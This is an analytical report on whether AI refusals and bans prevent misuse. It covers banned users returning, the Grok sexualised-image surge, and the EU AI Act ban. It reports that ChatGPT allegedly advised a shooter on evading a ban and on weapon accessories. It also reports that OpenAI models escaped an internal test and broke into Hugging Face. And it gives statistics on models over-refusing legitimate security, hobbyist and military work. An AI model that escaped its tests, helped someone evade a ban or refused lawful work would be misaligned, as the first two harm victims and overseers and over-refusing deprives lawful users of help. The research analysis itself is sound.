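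O'Leary also confirmed that the shooter had used a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who come back missed the shooter, and the company found the account only after the shooter's name became public. CP24 (2026) reports that the shooter used the account to get around the ban. O'Leary does not say in the letter when the shooter opened the account or what she used it for.

Later reports make more serious claims. In September 2026, Mother Jones magazine published what it said were the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), they included advice on avoiding another ban. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a further allegation that ChatGPT advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories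 in the months before the attack. These claims remain allegations, and Mother Jones did not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*, 2026). If the claims are accurate, the ban did not cut her off from ChatGPT's help, and the model failed to refuse some of the requests that mattered most.

One case can't show how often banned users return. OpenAI found this account after a mass shooting because it then had a name to search for. It has no similar reason to check on most of the people it bans, so the number of returns that companies know about is a minimum.

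The case also shows a weakness of measures that only withhold help. Refusals and bans work only if the person doesn't find another way to get help, and the shooter found one on the same website. O'Leary says that OpenAI, under its current rules, would report the June 2025 account to the police. A report might have led someone to visit the shooter, even if she could use other accounts or models.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

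On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a notice, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attacks that AI systems carry out with little human supervision. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked increase in these attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors. The attackers were using software originally designed to test an organisation's defences. One such program was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

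The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of this software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API lets other software use a model.) The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that could do only what a typical attacker could already do. But the tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers.

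Some of these attackers may have switched to open-weight models because closed ones refused or banned them. But if the same people had only switched models and kept attacking at the same rate, the total number of attacks would not have changed. An increase means that new attackers joined, existing ones did more, or something else changed, such as how many attacks people noticed and reported. A change in detection or reporting deserves some weight, because the NCSC says these attacks are noisy and easy to detect.

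Refusals could still have contributed to the increase. Someone who reluctantly moved to an open-weight model might discover that, with the right software, they can use it to attack hundreds of organisations overnight without any company watching. That person's *q* would be greater than 1. However, the same software also works with closed models accessed through resellers, and it would have made open-weight models more attractive even if closed models had never refused, so cheaper automation seems more likely to be the main cause.

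Resellers' customers are still using closed models, so the mention of resellers suggests circumvention as well as displacement. The NCSC's wording does not distinguish these customers from people who use open-weight models, nor does it distinguish people avoiding a ban from people looking for a discount.

The timing is also uncertain. Three weeks before the notice, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. The agency may have received more reports in those three weeks, or the two statements may refer to different things. Either way, the forum study's finding that AI had caused no major disruption in hacking applies only up to July.

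Monthly figures from the AI companies would help settle the question. If hacking with closed models fell from September as attacks with open-weight models rose, displacement could plausibly explain some of the new attacks. If both rose together, new offending would be more likely.

### How much the missing numbers matter

The evidence bears unevenly on the three quantities that determine how much harm a refusal prevents.

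| Evidence | Getting round the refusal or ban (*b*) | Using a substitute (*s*) | Relative harm (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum study by Hughes and colleagues | Harder since late 2024 | Some moved to offline models | Low for beginners, by users' own accounts |
| ReliaQuest | Demand for accounts that refuse less | Growing preference for open-weight models | Below 1, by users' own accounts |
| Talos | Common among attackers who left files | One clear case | Depends heavily on skill |
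| BI.ZONE | No evidence | Many posts, but no count of users | Low for beginners, in its tests |
| Anthropic's banned accounts | Hundreds got some help before their bans | No evidence | No evidence |
| Tumbler Ridge | One confirmed second account | No evidence | No evidence |
| NCSC notice | Some attackers use resellers | Some attackers use open-weight models | Possibly rising with automation |

None of these sources gives the share of refused people who get round the refusal or use a substitute, so any figure for *b* or *s* would be a guess. But the earlier formula puts the share of harm prevented between (1 − *b*) × (1 − *q*), if everyone who doesn't get round the refusal uses a substitute, and 1 − *b*, if they all stop.

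If *b* is 0.3 and the substitute does half as much harm (*q* = 0.5), the refusal prevents between 35 and 70 percent of the harm, depending on how many people give up. If *q* is 0.95, the range is 3.5 to 70 percent. The number of people who give up therefore matters most for tasks such as phishing and routine hacking, where free models are already good. This number is also the hardest to get from forums, recovered files and company records.

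## Sexualised images: what happened when one model's limits changed

AI companies rarely change a popular model's limits both suddenly and in public. But in the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X sent its built-in chatbot, Grok, a very large number of requests to undress people in photographs, and X restricted the feature within about two weeks. Other tools for making such images were available throughout, so this is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on how much misuse depends on effort.

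### A dollar a picture

"Nudification" services, which use AI to undress the person in a photograph, had been in business for years. Fortune (2023) reported that some charged $9.99 a month. By early 2026, most gave away a few images and then charged as little as $1 each, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). The institute found 181 such websites, which together drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Demand had been steady before people turned to Grok. Ten leading sites that Indicator monitors had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier.

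Money was therefore hardly an obstacle, but the services took some effort to use. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) divide the process into four steps: find a tool, upload a photograph of the target, generate the picture in private, and post it somewhere. Grok combined all four steps. A user replied to someone's photograph on X with a request, and Grok posted the altered picture in the same thread, where the person in it might well see it. Hughes and colleagues cite Grok as an example of harm that a model makes possible "out of the box", without skilled adaptation.

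### How the limits changed

Grok could do this long before the surge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a 404 Media report from May 2025 that Grok would publicly edit images on X to remove women's clothes. The later dates in the table come mainly from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | xAI, which makes Grok and owns X, adds a "spicy mode" for adult content to Grok's own website |
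| December 2025 | xAI rolls out image editing, and requests to undress people on X increase |
| 31 December | Elon Musk, who controls xAI, shares a Grok image of himself in a bikini |
| 2 January 2026 | French authorities open an investigation |
| 8–9 January | X limits Grok's image generation to paying users, and the European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 12 January | Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
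| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 14–15 January | X announces that Grok's account will no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing |
| Later in January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation of X |

### What the counts show

In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) give the best estimate of image volume before and after Musk's post. They used an analytics company's data to count the images Grok posted on X. To estimate how many were sexualised, they ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand.

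The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images and classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, a category that included swimwear. From that share, it estimated a total of about three million sexualised images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not examine the prompts, so its total includes images of invented people as well as altered photographs of real ones.

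| Period | Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | Conger and colleagues | All Grok images on X | 311,762 |
| 31 December–8 January | Conger and colleagues | All Grok images on X | More than 4.4 million |
| 31 December–8 January | Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million |
| 29 December–8 January | CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone | About 3 million |
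| 25 December–1 January | AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| 13–14 January | AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | Below 10% of images |
| 19 February–27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Intimate images of real people, made on request | About 3% of image conversations |

Nobody counted sexualised images separately for the nine days before Musk's post. But even if all 311,762 images from those days had been sexualised images of women, the number of such images would still have risen almost sixfold after the post.

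The number of sexualised images also clearly fell afterwards, but the size of the fall is less certain. AI Forensics compared the same kind of image at two dates, but measured only its share of images. The number must have fallen further than the share, because the limit to paying users also reduced how many images Grok made. The 3 percent that Fontana and colleagues found later isn't evidence of a further fall, because they used a narrower definition and a person checked every image that their AI model flagged.

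Some of the people who carried on in February and March were very persistent. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, 839 users obtained such images, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases. As with the booters, the less committed users may have left first.

### Where Grok's users could go

The easiest substitute for Grok on X was Grok's own app or website, which X's restrictions did not cover and where people could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics looked at about 2,000 conversations with Grok in January and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, often more explicit than anything Grok had posted on X. It is unknown whether those users had come from X. The restriction on X was also incomplete. The OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) records that Reuters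 journalists could still get such images from Grok in early February.

Some users may also have moved to paid services. In *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane describes X users who replied to sexualised pictures by asking Grok which app had made them or was best. Grok named nudification services and linked to their websites. Patane couldn't tell whether these users wanted a new tool or were advertising one. No published study appears to have followed Grok's users to other services, so the share who switched (*s* in the earlier formula) is unknown.

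### Had effort been holding people back?

If the total number of sexualised images rose when Grok became available, some people must have been willing to send one short message to make such an image, but not to take four steps and pay a dollar elsewhere. Had the existing services been just as cheap, quick and satisfying, people would have switched to Grok and the total would have stayed the same. A refusal also adds steps, so it should put off some people like this.

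Grok's output rose, but the total may not have if users were only moving from other sites. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who monitored X for 24 hours on 5–6 January. Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, while the five other leading websites averaged 79. If that is the average for each site, Grok was producing 17 times as many as all five together. Grok's users can't have come from those sites unless the sites had recently been many times busier.

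The weak point is that Grok posted its pictures in public, while customers of nudification services often keep theirs private. Someone who switched from a private service to Grok would have added to the count without adding to the total number of images. To cancel out Grok's increase, private services would have had to lose about 1.5 million images in nine days. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's figure of 40 million visitors a month works out to roughly 12 million in nine days. If one visitor in ten makes a single image, that is only 1.2 million images, so the services couldn't have lost enough even if everyone had left. If visitors make one each on average, a drop of an eighth would have been enough, and it could easily have gone unnoticed. The total probably rose, since it would be a strange coincidence for private use to fall by just the right amount, but traffic figures for the same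 sites in December and January would be much better evidence.

A rise in the total could also have causes other than reduced effort, most obviously publicity. Grok had been able to undress people for months, but the number of images rose sharply only when Musk posted his picture. Some new users may have already wanted such images without knowing how to get them, in which case publicity saved them the effort of searching. Others may never have thought of it before, so no obstacle had been holding them back. Still, publicity doesn't seem to have been enough on its own. Grok was still in the news in mid-January, with regulators announcing investigations every few days, yet the images became much rarer once X restricted them. The novelty may have been wearing off too, but it's unlikely to have worn off that quickly.

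People also copied each other. The Guardian reported on a sample of about 500 posts in which users coached one another on what to ask for. Each request on X also showed other users how to make one, so a few early users could recruit many more. Such requests would probably rise more slowly on a private chatbot that dropped the same limit.

Grok's built-in audience is harder to rule out as a cause of the increase. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that many people who make these images want to humiliate the target in public. Grok let them make an image and show it to an audience in one place, so it suited them better than a nudification service and was also easier to use. Part of the sixfold rise therefore reflects a kind of abuse for which the older tools were poorly suited, rather than just a small reduction in effort.

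The case is also an awkward test of refusals because Grok's limits loosened before they tightened. By the time X acted, millions of people had learned from the episode that such tools exist, and some may have gone on to paid services they would otherwise never have looked for. A model that refused from the start would not have had this effect.

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

The deepfake site MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned a forum for deepfakes, and closed on 5 May 2025. As already described, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found lasting increases in deepfake activity on three other sites, but they did not track MrDeepfakes users.

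Users moving from MrDeepfakes cannot account for all of the growth. One of the two unnamed websites gained an average of 737 posts a week above the expected level, and 111 newly active contributors. MrDeepfakes had received 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Even if it had been three times as busy as that when it closed, and every post had moved to this one website, those posts would make up little more than half the increase. Much of the growth must have come from somewhere else, such as better image generators or people new to deepfakes.

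The 4chan request board gained even more, about 3,300 posts a week. This estimate is less certain, because 4chan had been offline for 11 days in April and there were few comparable boards to test it against. Of 1,000 opening posts that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro sampled, 86 percent asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates. MrDeepfakes was known for deepfakes of celebrities, so many of these requests may have come from a different group of users.

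The Grok episode shows how small a specialist site can be compared with a convenient tool. One such site, MrDeepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Grok produced that many sexualised images of women in about five hours, although a still image takes less work to make than a video.

### The European ban

A much broader restriction began on 2 December 2026, when the European Union's AI Act started to prohibit AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably do it without significant technical modification. A general image generator may therefore now need to refuse such requests to be legal.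 The ban also applies to people who use a system to make such images.

Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms the maximum is the lower of the two, so a nudification service with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. That may not deter an operator outside Europe who doesn't expect to pay.

Much of what Grok posted in January might also fall outside the ban. The text refers to "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities", and a picture of someone in a bikini may show neither. Guidelines could settle some of these cases, and the Commission is taking comments on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Before the ban took effect, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argued in *Targeted and Ignored*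 that it should cover "gateway" sites, which direct visitors to nudification tools, and the misuse of open-weight models. They believe that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. If regulators deal with the big companies first, displaced users would go to those sites.

It is far too early to know whether they will. The table shows what researchers could look for, assuming the ban makes some services unavailable in the EU.

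| Measure | If people mostly give up | If people mostly move |
|---|---|---|
| Visits from the EU to services that obey the ban | Fall | Fall |
| Visits to services that ignore it | Little change | Rise |
| Downloads of open-weight models altered to make nudes | Little change | Rise |
| Price per image where services remain | Steady or lower | Higher, at least at first |
| Requests that mainstream chatbots refuse | Little change | Rise |
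| New images that victims report | Fall | Little change |

Visits to the services that comply would fall whether misuse stopped or moved elsewhere, yet that is the number regulators can most easily announce. Comparing traffic in the EU with traffic outside it could also make displacement look like success, because someone in Paris who connects through a server in Brazil will be counted as a Brazilian visitor.

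Victims' reports measure the harm most directly, but they may rise simply because the ban tells people they can complain. Repeated searches for deepfakes of named people would avoid that problem. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 whom the sites depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. Only eight, all women, had manipulated images online at the time. Eight is too few to show a moderate change, and old images can stay up for years, so a repeated search would need to cover more names and count only new images.

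Researchers also need a baseline from before people began adjusting to the ban. EU negotiators agreed on it in May 2026, and by June the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could no longer find nudification apps in Apple's and Google's app stores with searches that had worked in March. A comparison that starts in November would miss any earlier changes. The institute's figures cover December 2025 to March 2026, which includes the Grok surge, so traffic from October 2025 may be the best baseline.

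## Legitimate users who leave, and what developers no longer see

A malware analyst and a malware author can ask a chatbot the same question and get the same refusal, and either can then go elsewhere. The earlier formula counts only people who would have done harm, so it excludes the analyst. But refusals can deprive lawful users of useful help, and if those users leave, the developer knows less about how people use AI.

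### How users rate refusals

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, type a prompt, get answers from two models, and vote for the better one or call it a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. He distinguished ethical refusals, which cite reasons such as safety, law or decency, from technical refusals, which cite a lack of ability or information.

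| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave a normal answer, ethical refusals won 4 percent of the time and answers with an ethical caveat won 27 percent. Users seem to mind losing the help much more than getting a caveat.

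Many of the refused prompts were probably harmless. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30 percent of them, and the others included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals did slightly better on flagged prompts, winning 11 percent of the time compared with 7 percent. Pasch takes this as a sign that people accept refusals they consider justified. Some visitors may instead have been testing whether the models would refuse, and voted for the one that did.

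A user who dislikes a refusal won't necessarily switch to another model. Arena visitors see both answers at once and can choose either for free, whereas a ChatGPT user sees only the refusal, has to guess that another model would help, and may have to pay for it. Ethical refusals made up about one answer in 38, so a user might put up with them or keep a second chatbot for refused requests. Pasch also warns that Arena visitors choose to take part and may not be typical users.

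### Room for weaker models

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from the same site to estimate how refusals affect competition between models. The paper fits a discrete choice model, a way to estimate how much people value each option from the choices they make, on the assumption that they pick the one they value most. The model covers both whether users write a safe or a risky prompt and which AI model they prefer, given that it might refuse.

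Researchers found that closed models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but refused more often. This left room for weaker open models to compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated in favour of closed models.

Suppose, for example, that a closed model's answers are worth 10 points to a user and an open model's are worth 7. The user takes safe prompts to the closed model. If the closed model refuses half of the user's risky prompts and the open model refuses none, a risky prompt is worth an average of 5 points at the closed model and 7 at the open one, so the user takes risky prompts to the open model. If both models had to refuse half, the averages would be 5 and 3.5, and the user would take risky prompts to the closed model too.

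These market shares are estimated from votes rather than from observed purchases. Arena visitors didn't have to subscribe to anything or install a model, so the results may overstate how readily people would switch. A uniform policy would also be hard to apply to open-weight models, because users can remove the models' refusals.

Some of the risky prompts are lawful, and lawful users probably far outnumber criminals. If lawful users move to permissive models, the developers of those models have a reason to keep improving them, and criminals can then use the better models too. A strict policy could therefore raise *q*, the relative harm of the substitute, by driving away harmless users.

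### Refusing the defenders

Security work provides the clearest evidence that refusals hinder lawful users, because defenders have to study attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models, which dated from 2024, refused 12.2 percent of the prompts, if deflections and answers too vague to be useful count as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6 percent.

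Refusals were most common for some of the most important tasks. The models refused 43.8 percent of requests to make a system harder to attack and 34.3 percent of requests to analyse malware, but none of those to analyse logs. They refused 30.5 percent of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest.

The models refused 21.8 percent of the students' prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 percent of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the mention and tried the same tasks again, refusals fell to 13.7 percent. The refusal rate was highest, at 50 percent, for prompts that combined a claim of authorisation with attack vocabulary. That figure comes from few cases, since the overall rates imply that only about one prompt in twenty contained such vocabulary.

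Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them. Attackers can make the same claims, which is some reason to ignore them, but treating them as a bad sign penalises honest users.

The models in the study are old, and students can rephrase a question. Refusals caused a more serious problem for a professional team in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, stole credentials and moved between its internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its team first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which had to include real attack commands and malicious code.

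The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports that the models had escaped from an internal test and broken in without any employee's direction.

It is unclear how much the refusals hindered Hugging Face. Cisco Talos says that switching to a local model delayed the response, but Hugging Face's own account doesn't mention a delay. It does mention that the local model had the advantage of keeping stolen credentials within the company's systems, so the team might have had reason to use one anyway. Hugging Face also hosts open-weight models as a business, and few other victims could have switched so easily.

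Hugging Face also has a business interest in the policy debate. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". In its own disclosure, the company is milder, writing that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Perrigo also reports that within two weeks, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to develop open-source AI tools for defence.

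Hobbyists have had similar trouble. In autumn 2026 people were using Claude and OpenAI's Codex to reverse-engineer the software in their own gadgets, often to revive abandoned devices or remove advertising from televisions. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reports that many then met refusals or account restrictions, and that one man who had worked on Samsung televisions said OpenAI had banned him. An OpenAI engineer said the blocks were "mostly accidental" and the company was fixing them. Some hobbyists said they were moving to other models, but nobody has counted how many did.

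Some lawful work looks harmful almost by definition. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The strictest model refused 98.2 percent of the questions.

Developers know that they block some harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to catch requests that are merely close to harmful, and widened this "safety margin" for Claude Fable 5. When the filters catch a request about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. At launch, at least 95 percent of sessions never triggered this switch, according to SecurityWeek. But that figure covers all users, and a malware analyst could trigger the filters every day.

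When a good substitute is available, a refusal does less harm to lawful users but also prevents less misuse. GLM-5.2 spared Hugging Face much of the harm of being refused, and it would do the same for a refused attacker. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers still have the advantage, because they can choose any model while defenders must follow their employers' rules. That is probably true of skilled attackers, but the beginners on criminal forums, who struggled to run a model at home, may be less able to use a substitute than a company with its own servers.

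### Checking who is asking

If anyone can claim to be a defender, developers need a better way to tell who is one. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer looser safeguards to people who prove their identity and describe their work. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded its programme, Daybreak, to two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login.

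| Access | Intended users | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the usual filters | Everyone | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue, using GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters | Most defenders | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red, using the older GPT-5.5-Cyber | Approved specialists | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red, using GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved specialists | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference, so the refusals trained into GPT-5.6 Sol were enough to block nearly all of these requests. Daybreak Blue can still be useful for reviewing code or investigating a break-in, since such work seldom requires a new exploit. A high completion rate also doesn't mean better work. On another OpenAI test, which involved finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly because its reports were shorter.

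The completion rates show that approved specialists get answers, which is the easiest part of the programme to measure. Judging whether the programme works also requires knowing how many honest applicants OpenAI rejects, how long the others wait for approval, how many members misuse their access, and whether people who had moved to local models come back.

Small organisations and individuals may find it harder to qualify. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Authorised penetration testing, in which someone attacks a client's systems to find weaknesses, belongs to the next tier, so independent testers can't get that access on their own.

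OpenAI partly addresses this by working through security companies. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that approved partners can use the models on a customer's behalf without giving the customer direct access. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to getting Daybreak to defenders with few resources, such as water utilities and local governments.

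Approved accounts are also worth stealing, since there is demand for them on criminal forums. Since September 2026 OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to log in with a physical security key, so a stolen password is no longer enough to get in. A dishonest member could still use the account on someone else's behalf.

Verification can also make monitoring easier. Suppose 1,000 people ask an ordinary chatbot for exploits and ten of them are criminals. An investigator who picks one at random has a 1 percent chance of finding a criminal. If 900 of the lawful users move to verified accounts, the chance rises to 10 percent among the 100 who remain. It would rise just as much if those 900 moved to local models, but the developer would lose their business, and criminals who used the same local models would be harder to tell apart from lawful users.

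### What the developer loses sight of

When users switch to a model on their own computers, the developer whose model refused them can no longer link related accounts or alert the police or likely victims. It still has the refused request but not later ones, which may contain the target's name or show that the user has moved from idle talk to preparation.

Some users come back after a refusal, as the operator of the Takaichi campaign did, so the developer can still see what they ask for. A ban is more likely to make users leave permanently.

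Defenders lose information too. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts showed them which techniques attackers were using AI for. If those attackers had used local models, researchers would have had to wait for them to make a mistake, such as leaving their logs exposed.

Some organisations may automatically switch to another model after every refusal. Cisco Talos suggests that security teams consider a gateway that detects refusals and sends the blocked prompts to a model the team controls. This would save time in an emergency, but the developer of the first model would see only a series of refused prompts, without the context that might show they were legitimate.

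Even requests that an AI company can see may point to the wrong person. In October 2026 attackers broke into an older system belonging to OpenCode, a coding tool, and affected 1.4 percent of users of its online platform. Some users had stored keys there that give software access to paid AI services, and software developers reported unauthorised charges. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the breach was related to distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's answers. Critics consider this link unproven. In either case, an AI company that traced requests made with a stolen key would have found the victim's account.

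### Answering in order to keep watching

If a determined user will get the help elsewhere, a developer might do better to provide it and monitor what the user does. Whether that reduces harm depends on how often monitoring lets the developer stop the user in time.

Suppose every user in question intends harm. Let *d* be the chance that the developer prevents the harm if it answers and keeps watching, and *r* the chance that it does so after a refusal, with little more than the refused request to go on. Answering leaves 1 − *d* of the harm. Refusing leaves (1 − *r*) × (*b* + *s* × *q*), where *b* is again the share of people who get round the refusal and *s* the share who use a substitute. Answering is therefore better only if

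*d* > 1 − (1 − *r*) × (*b* + *s* × *q*)

The table assumes that *b* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.05.

| Share who use a substitute (*s*) | Relative harm (*q*) | Harm left after refusing | How often watching must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 38% | More than 62% of the time |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 64% | More than 36% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 52% | More than 48% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 91% | More than 9% |

Answering looks reasonable only in the last row, where nobody gives up and the substitute is almost as good. In the other rows, it would make sense only if the developer stopped between a third and two-thirds of offenders before they did any harm, which seems optimistic. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's reviewers saw a warning sign but didn't tell the police. A ban after the victims have lost their money doesn't count towards *d* either.

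The formula also omits people who would never ask a strict model for help but would ask one known to answer. A company that knowingly helps a fraudster in order to watch him shares some responsibility for the people he cheats in the meantime. The Dutch police who secretly ran the Hansa marketplace at least had legal authority to investigate crimes, but an AI company would be making that decision by itself. It would also have to watch many innocent customers closely for the approach to work.

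Answering a request so that the developer can keep monitoring the user is easiest to defend when the information is already easy to find online, the harm would take many more steps, and someone at the company reads the alerts and can act on them. General questions about how a well-known scam works might be an example. The practice is hardest to defend when a single answer could supply the missing step in an attack that kills many people, because the developer might not get another chance to intervene.

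Refusals can also help a developer detect misuse, because someone trying to get around one usually has to make several attempts, and each gives the developer another chance to notice. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every general-purpose bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, but aims to make bypasses slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

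A developer could also give a weaker answer instead of refusing, as Anthropic does when Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5, although Opus 4.8 may refuse as well. Suppose the weaker answer is as useful as the best substitute, and the people who would have got round a refusal still get full help. In the first row of the table, watching would then have to succeed about 31 percent of the time instead of 62 percent. The required rate is still high because the 30 percent of people in that row who would have given up after a refusal now get some help.

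## Should a developer refuse what rivals will supply?

Monitoring aside, if people can get equally good help from a rival, a developer's refusal prevents little harm and mostly inconveniences lawful users. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues made an early version of this marginal risk argument in 2024, during a debate over whether developers should release model weights. They wanted critics to measure the risk that an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and web searches.

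The argument that refusing is pointless if rivals will supply the same thing works if the substitute is equal and everyone who is refused goes on to use it. But an available substitute can be less convenient. The total number of nudified images probably rose when Grok began producing them, even though cheap nudification services already existed and Grok's marginal risk might therefore have looked close to zero.

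The argument also considers only consequences. A locksmith can justifiably refuse to let a burglar into a stranger's house even if other locksmiths would do it. A developer may likewise refuse to take part in a fraud, whatever its rivals do. Avoiding participation in wrongdoing is a weaker reason to refuse requests that are usually innocent.

### How three developers treat weaker rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for managing severe risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. All three let rivals' weaker safeguards affect some decisions, but under different conditions.

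Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the loosest wording. Google can consider other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The clause does not require Google to announce that it relied on this reasoning, or to stay stricter than the rival. Google also acknowledges that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

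In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, separates what the company will do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It adds that this has not happened yet.

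The policy makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use. If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. Where the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the decision. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic's risk reports must cover overall risk as well as marginal risk, so they can't leave out a large overall risk because Anthropic adds little to it.

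OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has the most explicit clause on this question. If a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change won't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and remain "more protective than the other AI developer". The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). Under a less conspicuous passage, which may matter as much, OpenAI's reviewers consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they decide whether safeguards are sufficient, and none of the conditions for lowering safeguards applies.

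OpenAI does not appear to have used the explicit clause, although it has arguably had grounds to. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as highly capable at hacking. By June the weakly protected GLM-5.2 had roughly matched the best closed models from February on short hacking tasks. Yet OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its hacking safeguards with every launch after February.

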